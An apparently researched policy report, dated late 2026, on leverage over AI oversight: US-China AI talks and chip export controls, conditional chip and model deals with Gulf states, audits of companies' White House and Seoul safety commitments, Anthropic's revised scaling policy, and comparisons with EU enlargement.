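As of early December 2026, the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, so the summit had not yet produced any result on AI. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, appeared to have been left for that meeting. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. An agreement between the two leaders therefore seems more likely there than one among all the members.

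### Whether tariffs or chip controls were part of the price

No published source shows that either government accepted the dialogue, the channel or the military understanding in exchange for tariff cuts or looser chip controls. The evidence against such an exchange is weaker for tariffs than for chips.

The two governments could easily have traded concessions on tariffs for concessions on AI, because the same officials negotiated both in the same week. The White House listed the results together, including lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a Chinese plan to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. But the tariff cuts were reciprocal, so each side was already getting a cut in return for its own. The two governments had also chartered the board that negotiates the cuts at their May summit, where they signed nothing on AI. The Shenzhen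 meeting then produced new announcements on AI while the tariff cuts remained unfinished. This counts slightly against a trade, though the two sides could have been leaving the tariff half of a bargain for Miami.

China does seem to have wanted chips. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a commentator's blog post that draws on Nikkei and Reuters, describes looser export controls as China's clearest request before the September summit. China did not get them. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his side had taken export controls concerning national security "off the table", and China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention them.

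On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a new rule tightened the controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day, but its account of the meeting still called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention chips. If China had been promised relief on chips, it would have had good reason to suspend the talks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, had predicted that the dialogue would survive tighter controls. He argues that China's authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit the dependence.

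The United States has bargained with some of its export controls, but for a different purpose. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the United States suspended a rule that extended the controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need. The United States still listed rare earths among its concerns in September 2026. China's hold over rare earths also means that each country can withhold something the other needs, so neither resembles the powerful sponsor in the external incentives model.

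The two governments' shared interests, and how little they have had to give up, are enough to explain what they have agreed so far. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Inspections or limits on training would demand far more of each government than a telephone line does, and might well require a trade.

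### American chips and models offered on conditions

The United States has come closest to a general system of conditional access with a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and let companies exceed the caps if they met security standards, including protection for model weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, just before companies had to comply, and has preferred separate deals. The table lists the main arrangements since 2024.

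| Arrangement | What was on offer | Main conditions | Purpose of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, a UAE company, April 2024 | $1.5 billion of investment and Microsoft's cloud services | Security safeguards, responsible use of AI, removal of Chinese equipment | Alignment against China, preventing diversion, some safety |
| UAE, May 2025 | American chips for a very large data-centre campus | Matching investment in US data centres, rules against diversion | Investment, preventing diversion |
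| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips for Humain, a state-backed company | Security and reporting requirements | Preventing diversion |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Cooperation on the supply chain for AI | Protecting technology from "countries of concern" | Alignment against China |
| Nvidia H200 chips for China, January 2026 | Licensed sales of a second-tier chip | 25% tariff, testing in the US, approved buyers | Revenue, control over who gets the chips |

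The most common concern in the Gulf agreements is *diversion*, in which chips sold to one buyer end up with another, usually in China. Reporting requirements aimed at diversion let American officials know where the chips are, but not whether a model trained on them is dangerous.

The UAE is good evidence that access to American technology can change what a company or state does. G42 had close ties to China, but from late 2023 it phased out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Its head said publicly that it could not work with both sides. After the agreement of May 2025, the United States granted access to chips in stages. The first licences, for American companies operating in the UAE, reportedly came that October, once the UAE had made plans for the matching investment. G42 had to wait until November for permission to buy up to 35,000 leading chips of its own. The EU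 used similar staged rewards successfully in the Balkans. The investment condition probably required less persuasion, because Emirati funds already wanted to invest in American AI.

The promise to the Gulf states may be less secure than the threat. KJZZ reported that on 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. If he applied this to the Gulf, states that had met the American conditions would lose part of their reward. Mint reports that the rule of 16 November also increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. A government deciding whether to accept new conditions on oversight would probably consider how the United States had treated governments that met the old ones.

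Pax Silica is a group of states that the US State Department assembled to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration, in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined in January and India in February. The declaration is not binding and does not name China, though reducing dependence on China is plainly its main purpose. It does not cover the testing of frontier models. The group includes several of the states that could make an agreement like Belfield's work by withholding chips from countries that refused safeguards, but they have not agreed to do so.

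The offer of H200 chips to China shows that a reward can fail when the target does not want it enough. By May 2026 American officials had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had shipped, according to Tech Trenches. The licensed chips were still not shipping in mid-September, according to Stan. The Chinese government had told companies to pause their orders and steered them to domestic suppliers, while some local governments subsidised data centres that switched. Bessent confirmed in November that there had been few orders. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times.

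China turned down the H200 on these terms, so the offer would probably not have persuaded it to accept oversight either. China may have objected to the terms as well as the chip, since a buyer had to pay the tariff indirectly and accept that the United States could stop deliveries. Looser controls on the most advanced chips, or on the equipment for making them, would be a much larger reward, but Trump has moved the other way, saying that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. The testing required before the H200 can be exported checks the chip's technical specifications, not model safety.

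A supplier can also withhold the models themselves, as the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. A suspension can push foreign governments towards oversight only if they know what they must do to regain access. Otherwise, they have more reason to look for another supplier than to change their rules.

### China's offers to developing countries

China is the most obvious alternative supplier. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own abilities, warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran also reports that he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, at the group's summit in New Delhi. China had promised training programmes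 for developing countries in 2024, and it recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference.

Press accounts of these offers mention no requirement that the recipients test or audit anything. China could not enforce such a condition on access to open models, because any government can download the same models, even one that refuses every Chinese request. In the earlier formula, p equals s, so the reward cannot induce a commitment. China may still gain influence if other countries' companies and officials learn to work with its technology. It could, however, reserve training, places on a shared cloud and membership of an organisation for governments that cooperate with it.

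The offers matter for oversight mainly because a government that disliked an American condition could run a Chinese model instead. It would still need chips to run the model, and the BRICS cloud that might supply them is only a proposal. India and the UAE belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and can take what suits them from each. Open models also complicate oversight directly, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

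### Where oversight and access have met

Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration about a year and a half before the chip deals of May 2025, which suggests that offers of chips did not bring them into the agreements on risk. The deals' published terms also do not require either country to join the network of institutes or to test frontier models. Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom belong to both the network and Pax Silica, but they are long-standing American partners with advanced technology industries and would be likely members of almost any such group.

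Microsoft's deal with G42 is the clearest exception. The two companies backed it with a binding agreement, written in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, to develop and deploy AI safely and responsibly as well as securely. A deal over access can therefore include a safety condition, at least when the supplier is a company with its own reputation at stake. But the agreement bound two companies rather than a state, and the sponsor's main demand was that G42 break with Chinese technology.

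States have also made cooperation on AI oversight conditional on trade. In September 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a technology agreement that included cooperation between their AI institutes on evaluating advanced models. The text made the whole agreement depend on progress in a separate trade deal, a condition unrelated to AI risk, and the United States suspended the agreement that December because of trade disputes. The two institutes had worked together before the agreement and could continue without it, so the suspension may have disrupted little testing. But it gives other governments a reason to keep their own testers, in case a dispute over food standards or digital taxes interrupts their access to another country's.

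## Audits of whether signatories did what they promised

The White House created no way to monitor the commitments it secured in 2023, and the companies agreed at Seoul to report on themselves. Researchers checking whether companies kept these promises have therefore had to rely mostly on what the companies publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored every company, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

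One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. The commitments do not define this, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own test. The company must identify such a team, and its documents must show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Adobe described an AI ethics team and some of its work, but scored 0 because nothing showed how much power the team had.

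A score of 0 means only that the search found too little public evidence; the company may still have acted. OpenAI, which also scored 0 on this indicator, may have had a powerful safety team that it had not described. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so silence on the others broke no promise. Silence about security may even be sensible, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

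A point can also be weak evidence that a company acted on its commitment. Companies that made no audio or images still got credit for marking them, which helped raise the average score for that commitment to 92%. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, information that customers want anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

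Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in the summary but full marks in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

### What goes with a high score

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members share information about risks. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earns some points directly, because two indicators concern sharing non-public information. But without those two, the gap narrows only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

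Early signatories also did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. However, six of the first seven were the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The data therefore cannot show whether the higher scores are linked to signing early or to Forum membership.

Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of company size, but it does not seem to be the main factor, since Apple came last and the two highest scorers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were much smaller than Google or Amazon. The top six companies all build advanced models of their own, while protecting unreleased weights had little to do with the business of several others.

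These scores don't show that signing changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed, and did not score any company that had not signed. A company that was already testing its models would have earned the points anyway. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the White House announced the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited the way those companies already worked.

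A better study would also score what each company had published before it signed, and do the same for similar companies that never signed. If signatories improved more than the others, the extra improvement would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of signing. This would be difficult for the 2023 commitments, because nearly every large American developer signed them.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

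The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because a company either has published one or has not. Twenty companies have made the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number was still twelve that December.

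| Where the company is based | Signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

The French company is Mistral. Two of the other companies without a framework had published something related. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

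The deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, seems to have prompted companies to publish their frameworks. Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul announcement. Nine more published one by the end of March 2025, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which did so in the first ten days of February. Nvidia was late, since METR still listed it as having no framework in mid-March. The count did not rise for the rest of the year. If companies had been writing frameworks for their own reasons, the dates would probably have been more spread out.

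The deadline carried no reward or penalty, so the companies may have wanted to avoid embarrassment at the summit. Another possible reason is that drafts of the EU Code, which would require something similar, were already circulating.

Embarrassment abroad seems to have affected the Chinese signatories less. Chinese regulators already require security assessments before a public release, but Zhang and colleagues explain that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophic risks. They cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign at Seoul but helped write a detailed framework for other developers to adopt.

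Any framework published since the start of 2026 would be harder to credit to the Seoul commitments, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. A company can also have an unpublished framework. Mistral, which signed the EU Code, may have written one for the AI Office.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

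A published framework may still promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. One criterion was whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on defining this limit, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

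The median overall score was 18%. The table compares the results with the White House scores for the eight companies in both studies.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
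| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies use different standards, so only their rankings of the companies can be compared, and these are similar. This is some evidence that the scores are not arbitrary, but both studies also give higher scores to companies that describe their practices in detail. Small differences in rank mean little. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at more than the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, which came third.

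A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already adopted each of these provisions, so it is hard to argue that any one of them is impossible. No company has yet adopted them all, however, and doing so could be a burden.

The gap between the best and the typical provisions was widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The 2026 Accord addresses this weakness by calling for an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it does much less about the vague limits on risk.

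The assessment measures what companies promise, but some companies do not keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Some promises also became weaker. A draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version did not.

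### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The best-documented case of a company weakening its commitments is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set stricter safeguards for each higher level of dangerous capability and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

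In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not clearly show when that had happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had been slow to act. Anthropic also said that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help from others, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

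These reasons all relate to competition. Anthropic argues, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind less responsible developers and lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The coalition models would predict this when restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage and too few others share it.

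The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund add that the policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now divides stronger safeguards into those it will adopt whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. It moved protection against theft by state hackers into the second group. The company also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

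Critics mostly object that Anthropic no longer has a clear point at which it would have to stop. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They still came to view the revision more favourably, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow.

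Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but it also implies that outsiders could learn little from the original promise about what Anthropic would do once stopping became expensive. The promise was still useful in the meantime. Anthropic says the promise led it to develop better filters against biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's example having influenced them, but only those two companies know how much it did.

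In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much less a company will do alone than it thinks desirable, though he said Anthropic's wait might grow.

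### Precise wording, penalties and access

Vague promises are hard to audit, even when the auditors agree on the method. The two people who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause, and recommend that a pledge state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had been three days late. Nobody could have identified such a small lapse if the policy had required only "regular" evaluations. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. An auditor who checks a company only against its current policy will miss such changes, so it is better to use fixed criteria, as both scoring studies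 did.

Penalties can make companies less willing to be precise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for meeting its legal duties, and Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin, whose objections appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the new framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. A legislature can avoid this problem by setting minimum requirements itself.

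Deadlines and clear tests also help, but someone still has to check whether the promise was kept. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that found at least as many ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards as participants in its public bounty programme had. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, but it had set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

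Outside evaluators can check more when they have access to the company. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The following month, METR reported that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which outsiders could not have established from public documents. METR had helped Anthropic develop its original policy, but it has also criticised the company publicly.

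### Checking the Accord's deadlines

An outsider could check the Accord's deadlines for December 2026 and January 2027 as follows.

| What is due | Evidence to look for | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The name of its head, and whom that person reports to | Whether the team can delay a release |
| External auditor under contract | The auditor's name, confirmed by the auditor, and the scope of the work | What access the auditor gets, and whether anyone will publish the findings |
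| Roadmap for technical controls | A public document with dates | Whether the controls will work |
| Minimum internal standards | The text, or a summary that the auditor confirms | Whether staff follow them |
| Board committee meeting | The members' names and the date they met | What they asked, and what changed as a result |

Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and, since its stock market debut in November, Anthropic are listed companies, which usually publish the membership and duties of their board committees and can face legal action if they mislead investors. An auditor may need to question OpenAI and xAI more directly. In 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven White House signatories how they had carried out their commitments, and six replied. Sending the same written questions to all six signatories of the Accord would reduce the problem of companies saying nothing,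 especially if the auditor recorded refusals to answer separately from admissions that the work had not been done.

Auditors also need to check company statements against the exact promise. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the White House commitment on sharing information, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because the commitment concerned information that was not already public. Similarly, a signatory of the Accord could describe an existing cybersecurity contractor as its external auditor.

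To learn whether the Accord changed anything, the auditor would need to record what each company had in place before the first deadline. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised should not count as an effect of the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, would be a useful comparison. If they appoint similar auditors over the same winter, customers or regulators are a more likely cause than the Accord.

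## How leverage over AI differs from leverage in regional cooperation

No other power could match EU membership as a reward, and no candidate could create an equivalent for itself. Other suppliers can partly replace what a sponsor of AI oversight offers, but the sponsor can deliver it within weeks and, in some cases, cut it off overnight. The table compares the two kinds of leverage, using EU enlargement as the main example of regional cooperation.

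| | Regional cooperation | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor can grant or withhold | Membership, market access, money, arms, diplomatic recognition | Chips, cloud services, access to models, contracts, market access, legal protection |
| Whether the sponsor is an outsider | Usually a much larger power that does not compete with the target | Often a competitor, or the home of competing companies |
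| The target's alternatives | Few for most EU candidates; Russia for some | Chinese chips, open-weight models, smuggling, waiting |
| Whether the sponsor can take the reward back | Aid, yes; membership, hardly at all | Cloud and model access, at once; chips, only by stopping new deliveries; downloaded models, never |
| Whether the reward feeds the activity to be overseen | Seldom | Compute and models do; market access and legal protection mostly do not |
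| How fast the leverage decays | Slowly until the sponsor delivers the reward, then sharply | Within months for a particular model, over years for chips |
| Whether the sponsor can see compliance | Laws, court rulings and embassies are public | Large data centres are visible, but most of what happens inside them is not |

### What a sponsor can take back

Once a country has joined the EU, the EU has to rely on sanctions. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that even the largest sanctions hurt a member far less than exclusion would have hurt it as a candidate. Access to AI need not have this weakness, because a supplier can provide much of it as a continuing service.

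Such a service can stop quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Two weeks later the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos, and on 30 June it ended the order (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

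The EU has never been able to act on a member that quickly. But the order also hit American customers, and a threat is less credible if carrying it out hurts the sponsor's own side. The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The firm adds that the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

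Chips are harder to take back, because after a breach the supplier can only refuse to send newer ones. Suppose, for example, that up-to-date computing is worth 100 a year to a state and that accepting oversight costs it 50 a year. If the state rents the computing from a cloud provider, it loses all of it when it breaks the conditions. If it owns chips, it keeps them, but they lose 40% of their value each year as better ones come out.

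| Year after the breach | Keeps complying | Breaks the conditions, rents from the cloud | Breaks the conditions, owns chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 150 | 0 | 118 |

A state that rents chips has no reason to break the conditions, but a state that owns them gains in the first year after breaking the conditions and loses only from the second. It may therefore take the risk if it expects the sponsor to relent within a year. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how fast chips lose value. If they lost only 20% of their value a year, the state would still be ahead after five years.

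Belfield describes a technical remedy called *remote enforcement*. A small extra processor on the chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. A shipped chip would then be almost as easy to cut off as a cloud account, but the mechanism would take years to develop.

In December 2026, Congress was moving towards a weaker measure. Its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to locate exported chips but not to disable them. Its co-sponsor Bill Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026);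 roughly, "Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track its chips").

A remote switch would strengthen the sponsor's threat but make the reward (R in the earlier formula) less attractive, because a government will pay less for a data centre that Washington can turn off. The buyer also has to consider whether the United States would use the switch only over AI safety or also in other disputes, such as those over tariffs. An independent agency that controlled the certificates might reassure buyers, if the United States agreed to give up control.

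### Rewards that add to the risk

Chips and models given in return for oversight directly increase the recipient's ability to build or use dangerous AI. Access to the EU market does not make a government better at evading EU rules, although progress towards membership sometimes strengthened Balkan leaders who resisted reform.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the risk from a state's AI development is proportional to its compute. If a deal doubles that compute, the accompanying oversight must remove at least half of the risk per chip, or total risk will rise. If the deal multiplies compute by ten, oversight must remove at least 90%. Nobody can currently show that it would remove that much, because evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

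The right comparison, though, is with what the state would have had without the deal. If it could have bought half of those chips from a supplier that required no oversight, oversight would have to remove only half of the risk per chip for the deal to be worthwhile. A good outside option for the state therefore reduces the sponsor's influence over the terms but also makes a modest agreement easier to justify.

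Nuclear trade had the same problem. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

Supplying finished services, such as a medical model that runs in the sponsor's own data centres, adds less to the risk than supplying chips. If a sponsor does supply chips, Belfield suggests limiting how fast they can exchange data. This would make it hard to join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training, though they could still be useful for running existing models.

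Rewards to companies also differ in whether they help advance AI capabilities. A large government contract helps a developer pay for its next model, whereas antitrust protection for a joint slowdown gives it no new capability.

### Sponsors that compete with their targets

A regional sponsor may break its promise because it has little to gain by keeping it. When the sponsor and target are competing over AI, keeping the promise also hurts the sponsor, because every chip it delivers strengthens a rival. The target knows this, so it has good reason to doubt the promise.

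In July 2025, the United States decided to let China resume buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip than the H200. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately asked companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to people cited in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026) (roughly, "Huawei fights back as AI chip shipments aim to double"), a United Daily News article that relays a Wall Street Journal report. EU candidates also become dependent on the EU, but they get a vote on its rules once they join, and the United States offered China nothing similar.

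Companies in the sponsor's own country can also weaken its threat. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed an earlier bill from the defence act. The bill would have let American companies buy AI chips before China could. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, and that the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. These companies would lose that income if China were cut off.

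After 1945, the United States rewarded Western European governments for cooperating with each other. No larger power can do the same for the United States and China, but smaller states control technology that both countries want. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest features on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best processors. In principle, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could block these exports to both countries until both accepted inspections.

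The Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military protection, and their companies need American customers and technology, so it is mainly the United States that can pressure them. The Match Act, a US bill, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). An agreement between the United States and China therefore has to be self-enforcing, with each side limiting itself in return for the other's restraint.

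### How fast the leverage decays

Withholding a model influences a target only until the target can get another that is good enough. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap is larger in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

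The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to the index, the four-month gap would be closer to eight months. Either figure is short compared with the years EU candidates spent preparing for membership.

The gap does not seem to be closing, however. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at about three months. A sponsor with the newest models therefore always has something better to offer, but it cannot keep any particular ability out of reach for long. A bank defending itself against new cyberattacks may need the latest model, while a ministry that wants translation can probably manage with last year's.

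Withholding a model may delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The model's developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. A sponsor cannot now stop a government from using GLM-5.3 by denying that government access to an American model.

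More efficient training also weakens controls on chips. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators should revise their compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

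These savings also help developers with many chips, so a state with few chips can reach a given level of ability sooner without necessarily catching up with the leaders. Export controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a known ability from spreading. If oversight is meant to prevent a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, its sponsors should expect the leverage to run out before the leaders lose their advantage.

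China's own chip production is growing fast from a low base. United Daily News reports that Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Its revenue from them should reach roughly $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's best, so Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal at most 375,000 of Nvidia's leading chips.

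The research firm Bernstein puts China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of America's and expects China to remain far behind in 2030. To catch up in five years, China's capacity would have to grow nearly 50% faster than America's every year. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, from about 30,000 a month to more than 500,000 by 2030. But they lack EUV machines, and analysts think China would need at least ten years to match existing ones. According to Tom's Hardware, their current methods also yield far fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's.

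Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the main problem was producing enough of them. He expected that shortage to ease considerably after five years. Even if he is right, American suppliers should keep a technical advantage into the 2030s.

American leverage over China has nevertheless shrunk much faster than the technical gap. China has decided to accept worse chips, so threats to withhold better ones have little force. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's hardware and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of China's AI processor market has dropped to zero.

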